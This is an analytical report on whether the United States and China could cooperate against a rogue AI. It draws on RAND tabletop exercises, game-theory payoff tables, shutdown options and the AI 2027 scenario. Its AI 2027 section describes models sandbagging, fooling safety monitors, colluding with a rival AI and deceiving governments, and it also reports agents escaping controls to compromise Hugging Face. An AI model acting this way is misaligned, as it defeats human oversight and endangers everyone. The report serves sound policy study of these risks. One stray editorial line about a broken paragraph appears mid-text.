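# US–China rivalry and the chances of a joint human response to a rogue AI

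## What a joint response would require and why rivalry might prevent it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the interests of people in general, not on behalf of any state. If one appeared and spread, the United States and China would be best able to stop it, but people disagree about whether they could work together to do so. Some expect their rivalry to hinder cooperation, or even to lead one of them to side with the AI. Others expect the two countries to set their rivalry aside because the AI would endanger everyone.

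A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its makers intended, but it is not necessarily rogue, since it may still be on its makers' servers, where they can switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. This can happen without any hostile aim, for instance when many automated systems react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Researchers define loss of control differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences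 that may be catastrophic. Two governments using different definitions could disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

The words "not on behalf of any state" matter because they determine whether the attacked country and its rival share an enemy. If a government orders an AI to attack a rival's power grid, the victim's enemy is another state, however capable the AI is. If no government ordered the attack, the country under attack and the country it seems to come from have the same enemy, provided both know that no government did.

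The United States and China matter more than other countries because of their AI industries and military power. As of late 2026, American companies offer the most capable models available to the public. Chinese laboratories are some months behind, but they release the strongest models that anyone may download and run. American firms design the most advanced AI chips, and China is building up its own chip industry under US export controls. The two countries also have the world's largest military budgets, and both have nuclear weapons. A rogue AI would quite probably start out in one of them, and much of the hardware it could use would be in these two countries.

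### Why one country might be unable to stop it alone

A trained model is a file that anyone with access to it can copy, including the AI itself. Even a single company can't stop a strong AI system by unplugging one machine, because such systems run across many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The company now wants shutdown procedures for severe cases that work without a human. But a company can only switch off machines that it runs or rents, so a copy in somebody else's data centre would keep running.

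Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supply. The AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but some of them may be enough for it to survive in one region. A country that shut down everything on its own soil could therefore still face copies running on chips and electricity abroad. In Gruetzemacher's view, dealing with an AI that has established itself worldwide requires states either to coordinate or to violate other states' sovereignty.

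A government might try to disable copies of the AI in other countries without asking permission. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examined three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. The most violent is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics and power lines below. One detonation produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of ordinary buildings would also weaken the pulse before it reached much of the equipment inside. An unannounced attack of this kind would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate.

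Shutting down the internet would work little better. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the rest in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government might manage to switch all the servers off, but stored copies of the address lists would keep most lookups going for about a day, and an AI that knows the numerical addresses doesn't need the names. Stopping the routing of traffic would do more, but it would require control of nearly all the big backbone providers at once, and most of those are probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical links would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer's remaining option, specialised programs that hunt the rogue AI or crowd it out of computing power, exists only as an idea, and such programs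 might themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that short-notice action by one country is risky and probably insufficient.

This finding applies to the worst case. Vermeer assumed an AI that had spread across the globe, or soon would, and left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. An AI that people catch early is a smaller problem. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a capable system has broken loose but before it has built up spare copies and machines, when the country where it happened could plausibly stop it alone, though that country would need more foreign help the longer the response was delayed.

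### What the states would have to do

In a joint response, rival states act together against a rogue AI. They warn each other, share evidence, shut down machines and networks, and refuse the AI's offers, and each of these steps requires them to give something up.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, the incident channel. A government that warns its rival reveals that a laboratory has lost control of a system and, by implication, roughly what that system could do. Evidence good enough to convince a sceptical government, such as server logs or intercepted traffic, also reveals where the sender's own networks are weak and how it monitors other people's.

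Shutdowns would be even more disruptive. Limits on training new systems do little about a system that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would have to focus instead on inference, the running of a trained model. That means turning off data centres, along with everything else that runs on them. Gruetzemacher ranks the possible steps by severity. In the mildest, operators isolate particular systems within a single facility. In more severe steps, authorities close cloud regions and break up networks. In the most severe, they cut power and industrial production, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

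The states would also have to agree on when to end the response. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the restrictions ease. If that is possible, a country that reconnects its networks too early can undo both countries' work.

Some steps depend more than others on what the other country does. A warning does some good even if only one country sends one, but a shutdown in one country may do no good if copies of the AI keep running in the other, and it leaves the country that shut down weaker than before.

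### The case that rivalry would prevent it

Rivalry between the US and China might prevent a joint response in three ways. The two countries might blame each other instead of the AI, the pressure of the AI race might make them hide or tolerate danger, or one of them might accept the AI's help against the other. Any one of these might be enough.

Blame depends on attribution, or finding out who or what caused an attack. A rogue AI that breaks into networks may leave much the same traces as a foreign intelligence service would, and when tensions are high the foreign service is the obvious suspect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, writing with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, stresses how hard attribution can be when an attack is carried out through hacking or sabotage. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology,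 whether or not it is true. Attribution also came up as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise built around a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Race pressure is the incentive to accept more risk from one's own AI because a rival may otherwise get ahead. It affects decisions before any disaster, when a laboratory or government sees a worrying sign and has to decide whether to stop and whom to tell. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as the systems improve.

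The strength of the pressure between the two states is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote president Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, some of the pressure on Washington comes from a view of Beijing that is outdated or was never accurate, but the pressure would be just as strong for as long as Washington held that view.

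In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an escaped AI could offer technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for machines and protection. A government tempted by this offer would face a commitment problem: it is hard to strike a bargain when nobody can hold one side to its promise later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks such problems are especially likely between people and AI systems because the AI's power may keep growing after the deal.

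There is a little evidence from games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024)|

(The last paragraph above broke off with a duplicated title and a faulty marker. Please delete it and use the one below, from which the section continues.)

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games in which powerful actors tended to treat AI as a race and neglect threats that required coordination to address. In most games, states raced each other through companies. The games are weak evidence of how leaders would act during a real disaster, because no real country was at stake.

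### The case that a common enemy would unite them

The opposing view is that a rogue AI would unite the United States and China, because an advantage over the other country is worth nothing to a government that an AI is about to overthrow. Shulman told Patel that all the major powers obviously have an interest in agreeing that AI should not destroy civilisation.

The best-known expression of the idea comes from US president Ronald Reagan's meeting with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Accounts of what Reagan said differ. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), the American record of a dinner on 19 November, reports him remarking that news of aliens approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth would unite all its peoples. Two weeks later, in a speech to school pupils published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan said he had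 told Gorbachev in private how easy their task would be under such a threat. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*, Gorbachev recalled in 2009 that Reagan had asked him, during a walk with only interpreters present, whether the two countries could set aside their differences if the world faced an invasion, and that they had agreed they could.

Gorbachev's public reply was cooler. In a Moscow speech, Gorbachev (1987) did not dispute the hypothesis but thought it premature to worry about such an invasion when nuclear weapons already threatened everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens* reported that Reagan made a similar comparison in 1988, likening nuclear weapons to a power from outer space and wondering why people did not recognise that threat more clearly. This raises a question for the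 common-enemy view, since both leaders saw the nuclear danger and still quarrelled over Reagan's planned missile shield, which Reagan called insurance and Gorbachev called a step towards an arms race in space.

### How clear the danger is, and how much time there is

The United States and China could unite more easily against the alien invaders Reagan imagined, or against a comet, than against a rogue AI. Nobody on Earth would have made those threats, everybody could see them, and a comet could be detected before it arrived. A rogue AI would probably come from one rival's laboratory and run on machines that people use every day.

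The common-enemy view assumes that both governments recognise the danger at about the same time and with similar confidence, while proponents of the rivalry argument expect the danger to be less clear at first. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Shulman describes a worse case, in which the AI has subverted its monitoring software and the reports still look good. Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. By then, however, the chance to stop the AI early may have passed.

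Rivals unite most easily against a common threat that develops fast enough to frighten them but slowly enough for them to act. Some incidents could unfold too quickly for humans to make decisions, leaving two suspicious governments no time to compare evidence. A slower incident would give them time to talk, but would also let each keep putting off an expensive shutdown.

### A stag hunt with numbers

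Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both sides do best if they cooperate, but cooperating makes sense for each side only if it trusts the other to do the same.

In an example with invented numbers, joint action against the AI is worth 10 to each state. A state that acts against the AI while the other stays out gets 0, and a state that defends only itself gets 6 whatever the other does.

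| One state's choice | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | 0 |
| Look after its own defence | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a joint response is worth 10 to each state, joining alone is worth 0, and staying out is worth 6 whatever the other state does. If one state thinks the other will join with probability *p*, joining is worth 10 × *p* on average, so it joins only if *p* is above 60%. At 50%, joining is worth 5, so even a government that sincerely wants joint action stays out. If both governments reason this way, each gets 6 when both could have had 10, even though neither is greedy or mistaken about the danger.

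If a record of honest warnings builds trust and raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other will join from 50% to 70%, joining becomes worth 7 and both join. Lowering the value of going it alone also helps. If both governments accepted that no country could defend itself for long, and that its own defence was worth only 2, the threshold for joining would fall to 20%, which is close to what the common-enemy view describes. If each thought its own defence worth 9, the threshold would be 90%.

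A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a state that stays out while the other joins gets 12 instead of 6, either because its rival has switched off its own data centres or because the AI rewards it for staying out. Staying out is then better if the other joins (12 against 10) and if it does not (6 against 0). Trust does not help, because even a state that is certain its rival will join does better by staying out. The payoffs themselves have to change. A penalty of 3 for staying out while the other joins would reduce the 12 to 9 and restore the stag hunt, but each state would still need to put the chance of the other joining above about 86% before joining became the better choice.

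*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because building such a system might start a war, create an AI that nobody controls or upset a state's domestic political order. That argument concerns the decision to build. It applies to a rogue AI already at large only if both governments believe that neither could gain from the other's shutdown or from the AI's help.

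## An exercise in which US officials faced a rogue AI

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise simulated a government responding to a catastrophe without knowing who caused it. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025 and published the findings that October. In every session, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. But before they knew that an AI was responsible, they discussed responses that would have ruled out China's help.

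The format, known as "The Day After", is decades old. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version, about a conflict with Iran, that RAND ran six times in five months, refining its ideas as it went. The newer exercises concern AI systems that nobody has yet seen. RAND expects US policy on such systems to develop mostly through crises, and uses the exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

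### What the players faced

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the players on the crisis. They then discussed options that their fictional staffs had drawn up and recommended a course of action to the president.

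| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth session. Some were very senior, including former deputy secretaries. The third session had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

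In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, services are failing across the country, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The players don't learn who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players receive confirmation that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack. These agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

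### Opposite responses to the same attack

In the first turn, players in all four sessions argued about who was most likely behind the attack, because their choice of response depended on it. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

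The players thought that the US government could not both mobilise against China and cooperate with it. Deep collaboration would require Beijing to shut down data centres and open its network records to the US. That request would be very hard to combine with a rapid build-up in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea, where the US navy would be preparing to fight China.

A mobilisation would also be hard to reverse. If Washington spent the first week preparing for war and then learned that an AI was to blame, it would have to ask for help from a government it had just threatened. The preparations would have damaged the trust that a joint response depends on.

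In all four sessions, the players worried about further attacks and said that uncertainty about such attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. The pressure to act would therefore be greatest in the first days, when the government knew least about who had attacked it.

Attribution also involves several separate findings. Players wanted to know where the AI agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, accurate technical evidence would lead to China even though the Chinese government had ordered nothing and was itself under attack. Investigators may be able to trace code to its origin well before they can establish anybody's intentions, which determine whether China is an enemy or a partner.

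### How sure a government would have to be

Invented numbers can illustrate why partial evidence might not be enough. Suppose the United States gains 10 by cooperating with China if a rogue AI carried out the attack. If China carried it out, the United States loses 20 by cooperating, because it has shared its evidence and switched off its own machines at the attacker's suggestion. Waiting is worth 0 in both cases.

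| US choice | A rogue AI did it | China did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with China | 10 | −20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability that China is innocent, the expected value of cooperating is 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20, which is positive only when *q* is more than two-thirds. A government that thought China was 60% likely to be innocent would expect to lose 2 by cooperating, so it would wait, even though it thought a rogue AI was the more likely culprit.

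Mobilising against China could have the reverse payoffs, gaining 10 if China is guilty and losing 20 if it is innocent. Mobilising would then make sense only if the government put the chance that China is innocent below one-third. If it put that chance between one-third and two-thirds, it would do neither.

Waiting also does harm if an AI is spreading. If waiting loses 10 when a rogue AI is responsible, the threshold for cooperating falls from two-thirds to one-half. Delay can also make cooperation less effective, because there are more copies of the AI to find. If joint action in the second week gains only 4 instead of 10, and waiting is again worth 0, the threshold rises to 83%. A government that delays to gather evidence may therefore need stronger evidence than it did at the start.

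The numbers also show why players in every session suggested spending more on rapid attribution. At 60% confidence, the government's best option is to wait, for a payoff of 0. If it could find out for certain who was responsible, it would have a 60% chance of learning that it could safely cooperate and gain 10. Certainty is therefore worth 6 on average, more than half the value of a successful joint response.

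### False evidence

A rogue AI trying to keep the two countries apart would only have to raise enough doubt to keep Washington below the threshold, rather than convince it that China was guilty.

Suppose Washington starts out 80% confident that a rogue AI is responsible, which is enough for it to cooperate. Investigators then discover that the attackers used servers linked to Chinese intelligence. Washington believes it would find such a link in 60% of real Chinese attacks but in only 20% of rogue AI attacks. Out of 100 similar crises, an AI would be responsible for 80 and China for 20, and investigators would find the link in 16 of the AI cases and 12 of the Chinese ones. The chance that an AI is responsible therefore falls to 16 in 28, or 57%. That is too low for Washington to keep cooperating, although it still thinks an AI is the more likely attacker.

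Washington could partly protect itself by expecting forgery. If it assumed that a rogue AI would plant such a link half the time, the link would appear in 40 of the 80 AI cases, and the chance that China was innocent would be 40 in 52, or 77%. That is high enough to keep cooperating. But Washington would also have to be suspicious of evidence in China's favour. A Chinese government that had launched the attack would have good reason to make it look like the work of a rogue AI, and would deny responsibility just as an innocent government would.

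Beijing would have to make a similar judgement about Washington, so the AI would need to mislead only one of them. If each government had an 80% chance of reaching its threshold, and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that both reached it.

Some misleading evidence might arise without anyone planting it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the exercise report, describes hijacked robots and drones carrying explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It warns that either a hostile state or a misaligned AI could organise such an attack. It also notes that many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and that China could use robots it had sold abroad for sabotage. If a rogue AI took over Chinese-made robots simply because there were many of them, the wreckage would support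 the suspicion that China was responsible.

The US military has already come close to acting on a false accusation against China. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the military had planned to intercept the ship. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

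No rogue AI was involved, and nobody was trying to deceive the analyst. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argues that the episode should be taken seriously because people were directing the AI throughout, while public debate focused on machines with bad intentions. That is a fair criticism of priorities, but the episode also matters for rogue AI. Officials caught the accidental error, which is somewhat reassuring, but only just before the boarding operation, and a deliberate forgery might get further. In a crisis like the one in the exercise, officials might also have to rely on AI tools to analyse the attack, and those tools could make errors of their own.

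The United States could also be the wrongly accused country. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the columnist Cory Alpert wrote that an OpenAI model's breach of Australian government servers had raised the prospect of hostile acts that no government had ordered. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect Washington. If the model had broken into Chinese government servers instead, Beijing would have had to judge whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had ordered the breach.

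### What the players wanted to have ready

Since so much depended on attribution, players looked for steps that a government could take while its investigators worked and that would be right whoever was to blame. RAND calls these "no-regret" options. They included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But a country expecting war would also strengthen its military command networks, so Beijing could misread that precaution unless Washington explained it.

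In all four sessions, players considered a back channel to Beijing helpful. They wanted to develop it before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could use the channel to coordinate. The two governments have since agreed to establish an incident channel, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) assesses as a confidence-building measure.

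Players also feared that China or other states would take advantage of the US while it was distracted by the attack, and they asked for flexible ways to deter them. Such deterrence is hard to combine with the back channel, because moving forces to discourage opportunism looks much like preparing to attack. The players had already concluded that mobilisation and close cooperation were incompatible. A limited deterrent, announced in advance and explained over the channel, might avoid the problem, but the exercise did not test one.

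Players in one session pointed out that the AI in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they wanted secure means of communication that did not depend on those networks. Otherwise the AI could block, alter or invent a warning from Beijing, and neither government could be sure it was talking to the other.

Players in every session worried about shutting down the affected machines. They doubted that the government knew which robots and control systems were in use, or that it could switch off the dangerous ones without switching off everything. It would need help from the companies that build and operate them, and many of the robots might be imports. Cooperation with China would be of practical use here because Chinese manufacturers would know how to disable their own products. Players also wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging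 from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Many players thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that if a rogue AI really had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. This may help explain why they were so ready to seek China's help in the second turn. In stag hunt terms, they saw very little value in America defending itself alone.

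### Who would notice first

In the second turn, players get confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, which a real government might not have after a week. Somani and colleagues describe how much would have to go right for anyone to confirm this.

Detecting a rogue AI currently depends on the companies that develop AI. They test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may behave differently in testing than in use. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, since people can modify and run them with little oversight. The players in Robot Insurgency similarly recognised that officials would need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks.

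If a company does notice something, it has to decide whether to tell the government, and companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers adopt clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, along with channels and legal protection for employees who want to raise the alarm. They also want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and want governments to improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.

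All of this has to happen inside one country before it can usefully warn another. A company might take a week to be sure of its findings, and officials might take another week to believe them. By then, the rival could be investigating the same attack and drawing its own conclusions. Containment becomes harder in the meantime. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls, malware detection and similar defences essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, which is roughly where Robot Insurgency begins.

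### How much weight the exercise can bear

Four sessions cannot show how often American officials would choose cooperation, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between sessions. RAND reports what players discussed but gives no count of votes. Its analysts used notes from the sessions to pick out the issues on which decisions seemed to depend. That is a reasonable way to discover what officials would need to know, but a weaker way to measure how strongly they held a view or how many disagreed.

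The choice of players may also have mattered. RAND looked mainly for people whose work involved AI or national security, and added others who had shown an interest in AI or whom its AI policy experts recommended. These people may be more willing than other officials to accept that an AI could act on its own. A real committee might include members who found the idea absurd and kept suspecting China after the evidence changed.

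The absence of a Chinese team is a more serious limitation for judging the chances of a joint response. The players wanted China's cooperation, but nobody was there to refuse it, delay it or ask for something in return. A Chinese team might have suspected that the rogue AI was an American weapon, or that the request to lock down networks was a trick. It might also have reacted to an American mobilisation in the first turn before the second began. Having Americans play the Chinese side would help only partly, since it would mostly show what Americans expect of Beijing.

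The AI's silence also made the second turn simpler. Players asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology so they could communicate with it, but the AI in the scenario made no threats or offers. Players therefore didn't have to decide whether to accept its help against China, or whether to believe that China had refused such help.

These objections weaken the finding about attribution less than they weaken the finding about cooperation. The attribution problem came up in every session, among groups with very different mixes of officials and analysts, and the finding does not depend on how a Chinese team would have behaved. The agreement that China's help was vital came from one side only, after the organisers had removed the doubt about who was responsible.

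RAND planned to run the scenario again, perhaps giving players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. That would be a good test of whether better evidence makes cooperation easier. In November 2026 RAND published findings from 26 further games in the series, which dealt with economic crisis and the effects of AI on business and civil society. The method has also spread to Europe, where Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These officials played members of their own cabinets, so the European games do not make up for the lack of a Chinese team in the RAND exercise.

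Two Moonshots, another exercise in RAND's series, shows what American players do when nobody has confirmed that an AI is dangerous. RAND ran it six times and published the results in October 2025. In the first turn, players learn that China's leadership has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

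Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a lasting advantage for whichever country developed advanced AI first were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the danger was already visible in factories and power systems, and players in every session wanted China's help. In Two Moonshots the danger was still a forecast, and players who doubted the forecast saw little reason to slow down.

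## A scenario in which the race keeps a suspect AI running

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a harder scenario than the one in Two Moonshots. An American company finds signs that its best model is working against it while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose team, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two endings when a committee decides whether to keep using the model.

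### A two-month lead and a suspect model

In the story, the American company OpenBrain leads the Chinese company DeepCent by about six months in mid-2026. China then gathers its AI research under DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal the American model Agent-2. By September the lead has shrunk to two months. But China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies, so it expects to fall further behind.

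By then, the US government has given a little thought to rogue AI. A small group of officials worries that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, and they agree with OpenBrain to prepare an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats wonder whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. But the government would rather extend its lead than negotiate, and Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty produce no agreement.

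OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only when someone could check it. As a result, Agent-4 is misaligned, though not yet rogue. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, regardless of what its makers intended.

The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. When Agent-3, an older model, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks. Noise should make them worse, so Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Tools that read the model's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, though these tools are known to raise false alarms. Researchers have also built deliberately misaligned models and found that their methods could not reliably detect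 or correct them. This shows that OpenBrain might miss a misaligned model, but it does not show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. After an employee leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. Those who want to continue tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would end the American lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

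### If the committee keeps using it

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 soon understands what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears.

By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. Chinese safety researchers have frightened China's leader about the dangers of AI, and he also fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public favours talks. But the US government is ahead and sees the offer as a sign of weakness. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees with them.

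In *AI 2027*, China's own model, DeepCent-2, works out early in 2028 what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have somewhat different aims, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing about the Americans. Each government gives its AI more factories and weapons to keep up with the other.

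In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to work for the good of both countries. Instead it inherits the aims of the two misaligned AIs. International monitors watch the old systems being replaced, and both governments believe they have made peace and checked that the other is keeping to it. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

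### If the committee slows down

In the other ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about the same research and catch them in contradictory lies, which convinces the company to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain rebuilds its AI from models whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human and, in the story, really is aligned.

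While OpenBrain rebuilds, DeepCent catches up. To protect the shrinking lead, the president gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. By December 2027 the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, but China fears the extra computing power will put America out of reach. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the available technology to catch the other cheating, so they do nothing.

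China's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has the same problem. They can't slow down without falling further behind, so they settle for a quick fix that every expert in the room thinks will work. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell them that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China suspects a trick to obtain its most valuable technology. It agrees to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 tampered with the tests, and the discussion goes no further.

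The warning is true, but it fails because Washington would have had reason to give it even if it were false. The players in Robot Insurgency worried about blaming China for an AI's attack. In this scenario, China has to decide whether to believe an accusation against its own AI from the country that would gain most from China switching it off.

DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, and the two AIs design a public treaty that also enforces their private bargain through Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, and American leaders go along with it. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, so China's leaders believe they have secured peace between equals. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the Chinese government.

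A note in AI 2027 considers whether the White House could use lie detectors to convince China of the truth. It predicts that this would fail, since China would not trust American detectors and DeepCent-2 might sabotage Chinese ones. The note doesn't explain why the White House would want to try when it was about to gain so much. People survive in this ending, but the two governments never act together against a misaligned AI.

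### What the authors argue and what they only narrate

Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the story as a forecast, not advice. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They think the committee should vote to slow down, but do not endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

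AI 2027 gives reasons for some parts of its story. Its forecast up to 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test results. It explains how training could make a model appear honest without making it so. It also explains why a misaligned AI might prefer to stay where it is, because its makers will trust it with more and more, while an escape would probably be noticed. It admits that Agent-4's scheming might well go undetected, in which case there would be no vote. It compares forecasting events after the vote to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

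AI 2027 narrates the vote, the Chinese offer, the president's refusal and the pact between the AIs without estimating how likely any of them is. It reverses the vote to create a second ending, and the 6–4 margin suggests that the decision was meant to be close. The story shows how race pressure could lead sensible people to keep a suspect AI running, but it is not evidence that they would.

### A mathematical model of the race

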